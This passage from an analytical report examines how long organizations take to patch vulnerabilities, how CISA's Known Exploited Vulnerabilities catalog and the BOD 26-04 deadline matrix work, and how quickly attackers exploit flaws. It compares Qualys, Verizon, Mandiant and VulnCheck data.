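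The 43-day median probably covers only the vulnerabilities that organizations finished fixing. If 74% of all the vulnerabilities remained partly open, the overall median couldn't be 43 days unless many had turned up shortly before the count. *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability?*, an older Tenable analysis of all kinds of vulnerabilities, gives a median of 40 days for fixing every instance in an organization and states that this covers only "cases driven to zero". Tenable, which also sells scanners, found that organizations took a median of 29 days just to assess all their instances of a given vulnerability, and fix times measured from detection leave out much of that period.

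The 26% is the closer guide to what an attacker would find if they need only one vulnerable machine anywhere in a company, because their chances depend on whether the company has patched every machine. If the attacker has already reached one particular machine, the survival curve is more useful.

### Has patching become faster since 2017?

Studies of patching span enough years to compare, but each used a different method. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) studied 28,000 enterprises from 2015 to 2017. It used logs from 82 million Windows computers to see when new versions of 12 common programs appeared on them, and internet scans to track 112 server programs. On average, it took over six months to patch 90% of the computers and more than nine months to patch 90% of the servers. Server programs stayed vulnerable for an average of 7.5 months.

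Two of the four authors worked at Symantec, and the enterprises were all Symantec customers that had agreed to share data with it. Kotzias and colleagues expected companies without security products to do worse, which would make the study's figures conservative. The study found that enterprises patched faster than home users.

In Qualys's 2025 data, organizations took about 270 days to close 90% of instances of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), up from about 170 days in 2024. Organizations should fix these flaws first, and they still take this long, so the slowest tenth of fixes has probably become little faster in a decade. A more exact comparison with the figures from a decade ago isn't possible because they cover different software and measure time from a different event.

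The share of KEV vulnerabilities still unfixed after a year was 9% in 2025, lower than in three other sources. *Patching, Fast and Slow*, Cyentia Institute's summary of several years of research with the software company Kenna Security, put the share at 16% for all vulnerabilities. Tenable found 32%. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites Kenna data from almost 300 companies in which a quarter of vulnerabilities took longer than 392 days to fix. Organizations may have improved, or they may fix exploited flaws sooner than others.

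Evidence is mixed on whether organizations fix exploited vulnerabilities faster than other vulnerabilities. Cyentia Institute found that organizations fixed vulnerabilities with known exploits faster, and that the difference was greatest in large organizations. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies by examining their internet-facing systems from outside, saw "little evidence that organizations fix exploited flaws faster". Those systems include many of the servers and network devices that are hardest to patch. SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) looked at KEV vulnerabilities on internet-facing machines and concluded that organizations don't patch "nearly quickly enough".

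The best recent evidence from outside the security industry comes from a single organization. *Speedrunning the Maze*, a study for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined seven years of the organization's patching tickets for 81 urgent security advisories covering 944 CVEs. About 40% of the advisories required a patch. The organization finished patching 16.2% of these within two days, 32.4% within a week, 56.8% within two weeks and 62.2% within three weeks. The median time to finish was 13.2 days.

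That leaves 67.6% unfinished after a week, compared with 68.1% of instances in the Qualys data. The figures are this close partly by luck, since one study counts whole advisories and the other counts single machines, and 40% of 81 is only about 33 cases. But they suggest that the slow first week isn't limited to Qualys customers. The organization was also working under regulatory deadlines for these few selected flaws, and the study associates such deadlines with much faster patching than usual.

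### Laptops take days and routers take months

Time to fix varies greatly by type of device, which a single curve for a whole fleet doesn't show. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-known exploited vulnerabilities, chosen because it had complete records of when exploitation began. On endpoints (laptops and desktops), organizations closed the median instance in under 14 days, even when a single vulnerability had over 12 million instances. For infrastructure such as routers, application servers and backup systems, the median was often several months.

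| Vulnerability | Where it is | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows printing service | 13 | 62 |
| CVE-2022-26923 | Active Directory | 13 | 55 |
| Spring4Shell | Spring, a framework for Java applications | 49 | 266 |
| CVE-2024-23897 | Jenkins, which builds and tests software | 63 | 146 |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup software | 116 | 196 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | Oracle WebLogic application server | 125 | 242 |
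| Cisco IOS XE flaw | Cisco routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ flaw | Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between applications | 530 | 459 |

The two columns show roughly how patch times were distributed. SpoolFool's average is nearly five times its median, so most machines got the patch within two weeks and a minority took very much longer. Qualys calls this gap the "Manual Tax" and attributes it to manual processes that are slow to reach some machines. In the Cisco figures, the average is close to the median because long delays were normal, so a team that dealt with its few slowest machines would gain much less than it would with SpoolFool.

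Endpoints aren't always patched quickly. Follina was a Windows flaw, yet 57% of affected machines were still vulnerable 14 days after disclosure, so the median time to patch it, counted from disclosure, was more than 14 days. A 2023 flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files, took 137 days to patch on average, and about 15% of affected machines still had it after a year. WinRAR runs on ordinary PCs, but the monthly Windows update doesn't cover it. How quickly a machine gets a patch seems to depend as much on whether an automatic update delivers it as on the kind of machine.

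Older data from Cyentia Institute show the same divide. It measured the half-life of vulnerabilities, meaning the time until half are closed, at 36 days on Microsoft systems and 369 days on network devices. Among versions of Windows, it found that the newest were patched fastest and unsupported ones slowest, with those in extended support in between. The unsupported Windows machines that Libeer counted in 2026 are therefore likely to be missing some old fixes, and they no longer receive new ones.

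The combined curve from Qualys is probably close to the curve for endpoints alone, because a fleet has far more laptops than routers and each laptop adds instances to the total. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) instead grouped KEV vulnerabilities by type of product. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected assets remained unremediated. Development tools were worst, followed by virtualization software and remote management tools. Giving small categories the same weight as large ones makes the results look much worse, even when the fleets are similar.

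This difference matters to an attacker, who can choose where to start. A company may have patched 95% of its laptops within a month and still have a router that has been vulnerable since spring.

### Why an available patch waits

Installing a patch on a router can cut off everyone whose traffic passes through it, while a laptop just needs a restart. The team therefore has to schedule router patches for a time when an outage is acceptable. Many organizations allow such changes only in fixed maintenance windows, perhaps one Sunday night a month, and freeze all changes during busy periods such as the end of the financial year. Before the window, someone has to test the patch and someone else has to approve the change. If the test fails, the patch waits for the next window.

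A patch that becomes ready at a random time waits an average of 15 days for a monthly maintenance window and 45 days for a quarterly one. Then large organizations often install it in stages, called deployment rings, starting with a few machines to see whether anything breaks. With three rings a week apart, the last group gets the patch two weeks after the first.

Omelchenko (2026) argues in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* that two organizations with the same average patching delay can face different risks if they release patches on different schedules. The paper models attackers and defenders who keep adjusting to each other, and calculates how much pressure from attackers a patching process can absorb before small gaps start to grow from one release to the next. With the average delay held at 30 days, releasing patches every two months lowered that limit by 17.4% compared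 with continuous patching, while monthly releases lowered it by 5.2% and two-week releases by 1.3%. The inputs are invented examples, so these percentages don't describe any real company. They suggest that a monthly cycle adds little risk beyond that of its average delay, while a two-month cycle adds noticeably more.

Omelchenko also warns against averaging emergency patches with routine ones. An organization that installs ten urgent patches in two days each and ten routine ones in 60 days each has an average of 31 days, although none of its patches took close to that time.

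Coordination also delays patching. *Speedrunning the Maze* found that the number of teams and people involved explained some of the variation in delay. It lists technical dependencies, outdated inventories and scale as other common causes. Even advisories that turned out not to need a patch took a median of 1.4 days to settle. For an organization with a 48-hour target, finding out whether it had the affected software could take most of that time.

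Some machines never enter the approval process, so speeding it up would not get them patched sooner. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops and "shadow IT" (equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department). Others are on a list, but nobody is sure who owns them, or the update would break an old application.

Organizations can remove a vulnerability by retiring the affected server instead of patching it. The SANS Internet Storm Center saw the number of internet-facing mail servers with a 2021 Exchange flaw fall in late April and early May 2023, and attributed the drop to the end of support for Exchange 2013 that April. Some owners apparently left the flaw unpatched for two years and then replaced the server.

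### Did the workload outgrow the people?

Qualys blames the worse results of 2025 on volume. It says teams worked as fast as before but received more work than they could handle. The number of KEV instances in its data grew by 78% in one year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, which is 7.7 times the 2022 figure. The median time to fix, among instances that were closed, stayed at 9 days.

Suppose a team can close 100 vulnerability instances a week and always takes the newest first. If 90 arrive each week, it keeps up. If 120 arrive, it closes 100 of them about as quickly as before and leaves 20, which move further down the list every week. The median fix time for closed instances barely changes, while the backlog grows by more than a thousand a year.

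Verizon's numbers fit this explanation well. According to CyberScoop, the median organization had 11 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If it fully remediated 38% of them in 2024 and 26% in 2025, that is about four each year, which is what a fixed capacity would produce. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

The capacity explanation fits the year-to-year changes in the Qualys data less well. Volume grew by 145% between 2023 and 2024, much faster than in the following year, yet patching improved at every point on the curve. Organizations also closed 68% more instances in 2025 than in 2024, so they hadn't reached a fixed limit in 2024. Teams may have had spare capacity that year and run out in 2025, but the published data can't test that. In older data, SecurityScorecard found that organizations fixed about 10% of their vulnerabilities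 each month however many they had, which is hard to explain if capacity is fixed.

The number of instances is also a poor measure of work, because Windows updates are cumulative. When CISA lists another Windows flaw, every unpatched PC gains a KEV instance, but a team that already installs every monthly update has no extra work.

Growth in the sample could also explain part of the change. In its main text, Qualys attributes the rising volume partly to "broader organizational coverage", but in its appendix it says the number of organizations grew only modestly. Scanning more machines at each customer would also add instances, even if the customers stayed the same. Verizon's count of vulnerabilities per organization rose by 45%. If that also held for Qualys customers, the remaining growth of about 23% would have to come from more organizations or more machines per vulnerability.

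A larger sample would also make patching look slower when time is counted from CISA's listing. When a company first scans an old server, the scanner may find a flaw that CISA listed months earlier, so the instance is late before anyone has had a chance to fix it. The data show signs of something like this. Among closed instances, the average time to close was longer counting from listing than from detection, by 5.6 days in 2024 and 12.9 days in 2025. The share still open after a week rose by 8.1 percentage points counting from listing, but by only 1.9 points counting from detection.

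More than half of that 8.1-point rise was already present on day 0, the day of listing. Owners had closed 19.6% of instances by the end of that day in 2024, but only 14.2% in 2025. Owners may have become less diligent, or CISA may have listed more flaws on or soon after the day their patches appeared. The second change would have left owners less time to patch before the listing, lowering the share even if they patched as quickly as before.

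The decline in 2025 was probably real but smaller than the survival curves suggest, and the growth to 7.7 times the 2022 volume is a poor measure of how much harder the work became for any one organization. The drop in Verizon's figure from 38% to 26% is better evidence, since adding more organizations doesn't automatically inflate it. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Qualys and Tenable both supplied data to Verizon.

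In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a post on Qualys's blog, Abbasi (2026) concludes that no incremental investment in "staffing, tooling, or process" can close the gap. Qualys sells software that automates remediation, and the post ends by presenting that software as the solution. Abbasi also cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human review and approval. The main support for this is that the share of vulnerabilities still open a week after detection stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years.

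Although the average stayed the same for four years, some organizations patch much faster. Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, a set of slides using the same 50% and 90% measures as Kotzias and colleagues, compared enterprises with more than 1,000 computers. The fastest, in hotels, restaurants and leisure, patched 90% of its machines in under ten days, while the slowest, in capital markets, took about 500. Financial and insurance companies still made up most of the top ten. The results cover ordinary desktop programs, not routers, but they show that a large organization can patch PCs much faster than is usual.

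Data from 2026 could test the capacity explanation. All of these measurements end in autumn 2025, and by September 2026 Microsoft's monthly batch of fixes was more than five times as large. If teams were already at their limit, a fixed group of organizations scanning the same machines should have more than 35% of KEV instances still open at day 28 in the 2026 data.

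## What do catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities record, and what deadlines do they set?

A catalog of exploited vulnerabilities records which flaws attackers are known to have used and when the catalog's publisher listed them. CISA's KEV catalog had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. From December 7, US federal civilian agencies have three or 14 days to fix a listed flaw, depending on where the machine is and what the flaw lets an attacker do.

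### How a vulnerability enters the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a vulnerability to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy before it enters the agency's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, adds a fourth condition in *KEVology*, relevance to federal civilian agencies. In practice, this also covers critical infrastructure and some allied governments.

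The evidence has to come from a real attack, but the attack doesn't have to succeed. If someone runs exploit code against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers, CISA counts it as attempted exploitation. Scanning for vulnerable machines doesn't count, and neither does a published proof of concept. A listing therefore doesn't prove that anyone has broken into an organization through the flaw.

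Most of the evidence of exploitation comes from security vendors, researchers and partners, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog. CISA's analysts also search public reports every day and leave a flaw out of the catalog if they aren't sure a report is accurate. They add a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used it, but they may learn this long after the first attack.

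The remedy is usually a patch, sometimes a change of settings, and occasionally, when there is no other option, to stop using the product. A flaw with no realistic remedy stays off the list even if attackers are using it. Beardsley says this is why CVE-2022-21894, a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, was still missing in January 2026. Mitigating it took effort and expertise, and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows.

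An entry is about a dozen lines long. The one for CVE-2025-14847, a flaw in the database program MongoDB, names the vendor and product, describes the flaw in two sentences and links to further details. It also gives the date CISA added the flaw (December 29, 2025), the deadline for agencies to act (January 19, 2026) and the required action. Another field shows whether ransomware groups have used the flaw. They have used about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog.

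CISA also lists flaws in products past their end of support, because it doesn't assume that owners have switched them off. If such a product has no fix, the required action is to remove it from the network.

### How large is the catalog?

CISA's catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 more by November 27, compared with 224 in 2025, apparently up to the same date. Additions therefore rose by 45% and the list grew by 22%, though the KBY headline gives 45% as the growth in the list.

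CISA's catalog contains a tiny share of all known vulnerabilities. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports 1,766 CISA entries on November 3, 2026, in a database with 418,263 CVE records, or about 0.4%. Attackers have probably exploited a larger share. CISA's guidance for the 2021 directive put that share at "less than 4%", so there could be several times as many exploited flaws as the catalog contains.

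Many listed flaws wouldn't get an attacker into a network. Of the 1,488 entries listed on January 14, 2026, Beardsley found 483 (32%) that work over the network, need no login or user action, and let the attacker alter the system's data or programs. Most of the others require an account, or a victim who opens a malicious page or file, and 24 can only take a system offline.

### The 2021 rules

A binding operational directive (BOD) is an order that federal civilian agencies must follow. It doesn't apply to companies, national security systems, or certain defense and intelligence systems. BOD 22-01, from November 2021, gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these limits in cases of grave risk.

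In practice, the normal limit became 21 days, which Beardsley found in 985 of the 1,488 entries (66%). Only 16 entries allowed less than a week, and six of those, for flaws in Cisco, Microsoft and Citrix products, allowed a single day. Old flaws didn't always get six months. For example, CISA allowed 21 days for a 2018 flaw in Sierra Wireless equipment that it listed in December 2025. Even before the rules changed, SC Media reported three-day deadlines for two flaws that CISA listed in January and April 2026.

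An agency that couldn't fix a flaw by the deadline had to take the machine off its network. CISA granted no waivers, but it accepted isolation as a form of removal. CISA expected most machines that couldn't be updated to be old, unsupported ones that had to keep running, so isolating them was often the only practical way to comply.

### Four questions and sixteen cases

On June 10, 2026, BOD 26-04 replaced BOD 22-01, along with a 2019 directive on severe flaws in internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, since it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

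- Is the machine publicly exposed, so that untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the vulnerable software, or reveal everything on the system?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations. In the table below, "triage" means forensic triage, a quick check for signs that someone has already broken into the machine.

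| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

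"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes triage as compulsory for every listed flaw that gives total control, but the table lets an agency skip it if the machine isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the exploit. The deadline in that case is 14 days.

That exception probably covers many Windows flaws, including CVE-2026-85880, the message-passing flaw that CISA listed on September 8, 2026. An attacker would normally need to be running code on the machine already to use it. If the exploit isn't automatable and gives total control, the limit is 14 days for an office laptop that can't be reached from the internet and three days, with triage, for an internet-facing server. A laptop patched on September 24 would have missed its deadline by two days. If CISA had never listed the flaw, the laptop's owner could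 have waited for the next major upgrade, which might be years away.

The second example is a public web server with a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control. This flaw has a three-day deadline and requires triage. A recent case had a similarly short deadline. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday, October 27 that agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

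Taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It wouldn't change the deadline for this web server, because a listed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days, with triage, whether or not the machine is exposed. If the exploit gave only partial control, disconnecting the server would extend the limit from three days to 14.

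The catalog still gives each entry one due date, although exposure differs between machines. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported that, among the August 2026 listings, a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database had a deadline of three days and one in libuser, a Linux component, had two weeks. The libuser flaw is useful only to an attacker already on the machine. These dates seem to reflect where such software usually runs, so an agency with an unusual setup would have to work out its own deadline.

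CISA publishes the answers to every question except exposure. BOD 26-04 describes these answers as available for every CVE, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs have them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers. CISA began publishing the answers in 2024 and focused on new and recent CVEs, so the gap is probably largest for old flaws, which are common on neglected machines.

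### Can agencies fix a flaw in three days?

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that when CISA applied the new rules to one large agency's vulnerabilities, only 1% had a three-day limit, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued that putting off low-risk work would free up time for the most urgent patches. CISA had discussed the new limits with a few agencies beforehand.

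Beardsley expected three-day deadlines to be frequent, and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. Frequent deadlines are compatible with CISA's 1% figure, which Tenable describes as a share of vulnerability instances. An agency with two million open instances would have 20,000 in the three-day group. One update may close many of them, but even a few separate patches a week would keep a team permanently on emergency work.

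Deferring low-risk flaws saves less work than the 60% suggests, because the cumulative Windows update that fixes an urgent flaw also fixes the ones an agency was allowed to defer. Deferral saves more work when each product needs a separate patch. Deferral also doesn't shorten the wait for a maintenance window or for a test to finish. The organization in *Speedrunning the Maze*, which also faced regulatory deadlines, finished only about one in six of its urgent patches within two days.

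Triage adds work in the same three days. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a listing whether they need triage. Within the first 24 hours, and before installing the patch, they should then copy the machine's memory, which is lost when the machine is switched off. A written report is due by the end of the third day.

Agencies had until August 9 to update their processes and have until December 7 to meet the new limits, according to Securin's *SSVC just got teeth*. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same December deadline for its matching rules.

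Little public evidence shows how well agencies met the old deadlines. BOD 22-01 required them to report their progress but didn't penalize those that missed a date, as SecurityWeek noted. CISA had to send a status report each year to the Secretary of Homeland Security and two White House officials, but the directive didn't require it to publish the report. To justify the new directive, CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that 26% of KEV vulnerabilities were fully remediated, but that figure covers organizations in general, so federal agencies may have done better or worse.

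Even if the agency in CISA's trial met every deadline, 60% of its vulnerabilities could remain until the next upgrade. Most would be hard to exploit from outside, but an attacker can combine several. Securin gives the example of a flaw in an internet-facing IBM web server and another in Kerberos, the login system inside a Windows network. Neither is in the KEV catalog, so neither looks urgent, but an attacker on the internet can use them together to gain control of the organization's Windows accounts. The matrix limits this risk a little, because it allows at most 60 days to fix a flaw on an exposed machine.

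### What the catalog leaves out

The catalog doesn't record how many machines have a given flaw. An entry may cover anything from software on hundreds of millions of PCs to a single model of video recorder. For some flaws, such as Log4Shell, nobody has a good count. Software makers have built the logging component that contains Log4Shell into hundreds or thousands of products, and Beardsley describes the tools for finding it as patchy. Scanner data on KEV-listed flaws will also miss some of the machines with Log4Shell.

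A catalog of exploited vulnerabilities can't include attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Vendors differ in how willing they are to share information about attacks, and some withhold it to protect their reputations. The catalog also leaves out attacks through weak passwords or careless settings, because these have no CVE.

Entries also don't record whether a public exploit exists. Beardsley matched the 1,488 entries to Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools, and found at least one module for 464 of them (31%). The share with public exploit code is higher, because other exploits circulate outside Metasploit.

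### Other catalogs

CISA's catalog is neither the largest nor always the first to list a flaw. CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, compared several on September 18, 2026:

| Catalog | Entries | Main evidence | Median days from CVE publication to listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 1,715 | Reports from vendors and others | 251 |
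| Previdian | 2,893 | Public reports | 278 |
| Shadowserver | 1,313 | Its own honeypots | 532 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50 | National incident response teams | 117 |

CISA's catalog was missing 1,261 (42%) of the 2,976 different vulnerabilities in the catalogs on the page. Some of these may have weaker evidence of exploitation or affect products that US agencies don't use. The EU's catalog is much smaller but growing, and had 82 entries by November 3.

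Catalogs that list the same vulnerability do not always provide independent evidence that it was exploited. When two or more catalogs share an entry, they list it on the same day in 44% of cases, and CIRCL notes that this is often because one has copied the other's date. Three catalogs' entries for a vulnerability may all come from one report. Honeypot data are more independent, but a honeypot can detect only attacks aimed at the software it imitates.

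This comparison leaves out VulnCheck's catalog, which many people in the field regard as broader than CISA's, according to Beardsley. He also says it sometimes lists a flaw first. VulnCheck can list a flaw that has no remedy and no relevance to federal agencies. Garrity says its evidence often comes "days, months, or even years" before a CISA listing, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

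CISA has good reason to be slower, since one mistaken entry would create work at more than a hundred agencies. But the delay has mattered more since June. Only CISA's catalog counts under BOD 26-04, so an agency can treat a flaw as unexploited, and perhaps leave it until the next upgrade, even when another catalog already has evidence of attacks.

### Listing dates that pass for exploitation dates

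No catalog can reliably show when exploitation began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to measure the time between exploitation and patch for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. For each one, they took the earliest dated evidence of exploitation and of a patch, and recorded what kind of evidence each was.

Of the vulnerabilities, 3,756 had an exploitation date, but 2,401 of those dates (64%) were just the day a catalog listed the flaw. Another 875 (23%) were first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, and 343 came from Telegram posts that a language model classified as reports of exploitation. More than a quarter of the dates fell on days when someone added a large batch at once, such as November 3, 2021, when CISA opened its catalog with 287 entries.

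A late listing can make attacks that began before a patch appear to have begun after it. Suppose attackers start using a flaw on March 1, the vendor issues a patch on March 10, and CISA lists the flaw on June 1. The flaw was a zero-day for nine days. Someone who treats the listing date as the start of exploitation will conclude that the patch came 83 days before the attacks.

Patch dates were even harder to find. Only 590 vulnerabilities (15.7%) had one, and most of these were from Red Hat or Microsoft. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 of them because the exploitation date fell on a batch day. In another 89 cases, they couldn't tell whether the patch or the exploitation came first.

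Of the 366 pairs that remained, 307 had a patch date before the exploitation date, with a median gap of 188 days. For most of these, the exploitation date was only the date a catalog listed the flaw, long after its patch appeared. In the other 59 pairs, the patch came after the exploitation date, by a median of 7.6 days. But 50 of those also used a catalog listing as the exploitation date, so attackers may have had much longer than a week before the patch.

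Such figures are sensitive to errors in the data. In the first version, one tool had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting this cut the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

Patch latency counted from listing leaves out the time between a flaw's publication and its listing, a median of 251 days by CIRCL's count. An agency that patches a flaw listed 251 days after publication within 14 days of the listing meets its deadline, but the machine may have been open to attack for up to 265 days. Old flaws that CISA added in the catalog's early days raise this median, and CISA listed a quarter of all entries within eight days of publication.

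If attackers were using a flaw before a catalog listed it, the time from disclosure to listing overestimates the time to exploit.

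## How soon does a working exploit appear, and how has AI changed that?

Exploit code for a new vulnerability, if anyone publishes it, usually appears within days or weeks of disclosure. AI agents can now write some exploits from a published fix in less than a day, and attackers used them to do this in 2026. The most quoted figure on attackers' speed, that the first attack comes an average of seven days before the patch, mainly describes zero-days. Among flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, the median delay ranged from a few weeks to just over a year, depending on which flaws the source counted.

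### Why the average fell below zero

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures time to exploit from the release of the patch, so a zero-day, which is exploited before the patch is released, has a negative value. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives Mandiant's averages up to early 2021. Help Net Security gives the averages for 2021 to 2023 in *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) and the two most recent averages in *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

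| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Because these are means, a few zero-days that stayed hidden for months can outweigh many ordinary cases. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches come out, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is (9 × 10 − 160) / 10, or minus seven days, but the median is ten days, which is how long owners had to install the fix for nine of the ten flaws.

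Some real zero-days have stayed hidden that long. Qualys dates the first use of one Windows kernel flaw to 182 days before disclosure. It also notes that Google's mean for 2024 covers only 112 vulnerabilities. One such case lowers that mean by 1.6 days, so four would be enough to explain the whole drop from 5 days to minus 1.

Zero-days also make up most of the sample. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities in Mandiant's 2023 data, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. But attackers' use of zero-days didn't grow as the mean fell below zero. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

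Decisions about outliers can change the result even more. The 5-day mean for 2023 leaves out 15 vulnerabilities with unusually long delays, and including them raises the mean to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. That account is probably wrong in some detail, because the 15 would have to average more than a year to have this effect, and the article mentions only two that took longer than six months. Even so, a method that can give either 5 or 47 days for the same year is a poor basis for comparing years.

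Mandiant's definition of a zero-day also excludes end-of-life technologies, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024). A product that no longer gets patches has no patch date to count from, so the series offers little evidence about unsupported machines.

### How long a typical n-day takes

Attackers exploited 29% of the 41 n-days in Mandiant's analysis within a week of the patch and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine, so the median time to exploitation was a little under a month. They exploited nearly all the rest within six months.

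A larger dataset gives a much longer delay. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June 2026. The median time from CVE publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Those medians include flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication, which made up 23% of the 2026 total. Removing them gives this distribution:

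| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–31 days | 80 (13%) | 75 (20%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (36%) | 156 (41%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (15%) | 56 (15%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (19%) | 37 (10%) |
| Over 4 years | 111 (18%) | 55 (15%) |
| Total | 628 | 379 |

The median delay for these later-exploited flaws was just over a year in 2025 and roughly six to eight months in early 2026. Mandiant's n-days appear to be exploited faster mainly because its sample covers only flaws disclosed in 2023 and was examined by autumn 2024, so it could not include a flaw first exploited four years after disclosure. VulnCheck counts flaws of any age. Its dates also record when evidence of exploitation appeared, which may be long after the first attack. About a third of the flaws VulnCheck added in 2026 are in website management software, mostly WordPress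 plugins, so its figures are only a rough guide to office networks.

The data show some acceleration. VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws exploited 1 to 31 days after publication in half a year, against 80 in all of 2025. This is partly because attackers had more new flaws to choose from, as the number of published CVEs rose 45% from the previous half-year. When VulnCheck adds the flaws exploited on or before publication, the total has stayed near 200 per half-year. Some flaws may also have moved into the 1-to-31-day group because their CVEs came out sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* explains that a vendor sometimes publishes an advisory first and the CVE follows only after attacks have begun, so exploitation before the CVE doesn't always mean a zero-day.

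Security companies often quote far shorter times. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure, according to an article on data from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days and a mean of 28.5 from publication to listing in CISA's catalog. CIRCL's median for the same catalog was 251 days, but Rapid7 apparently counts only newly disclosed severe flaws, while CIRCL counts every entry.

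*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours of the code's publication, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes. The 91% probably covers only flaws CrowdStrike saw attackers use, because it can't apply to every flaw with public code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, but that year it added only about 420 CVEs with 2025 identifiers, or 4% as many, to its catalog of exploited flaws. Mandiant found no known exploitation for 72% of the 2023 flaws with public exploits or proofs of concept.

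Data on exploit code itself are older. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to CVEs and found that 14% came out before the patch and 50% within a month after it. The average was 37 days after the patch. For exploits good enough to enter one of the major attack frameworks, Tenable reports a median time from CVE publication to exploit of three days and a mean of about 21. Exploit counts have since become harder to interpret. They grew 16.5% in 2025, and VulnCheck attributes much of that growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

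### Fifty-two races between attackers and defenders

Qualys compared how quickly attackers exploited 52 vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog with how quickly organizations patched them, counting both from disclosure. Attackers had exploited 26 of them before disclosure and exploited another three on the day of disclosure. For about 46 of the 52 (88%), the average organization patched after exploitation had begun.

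In 29 cases, attacks began on or before the day of disclosure, so defenders could not have patched first. Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool, was exploited for 30 days before disclosure. Those 30 days account for about 12,000 of the average affected organization's 33,000 exposure-days, and faster patching could not have prevented those 12,000. Organizations could have patched first in the other 23 cases, but they were too slow in about 17 of them (74%).

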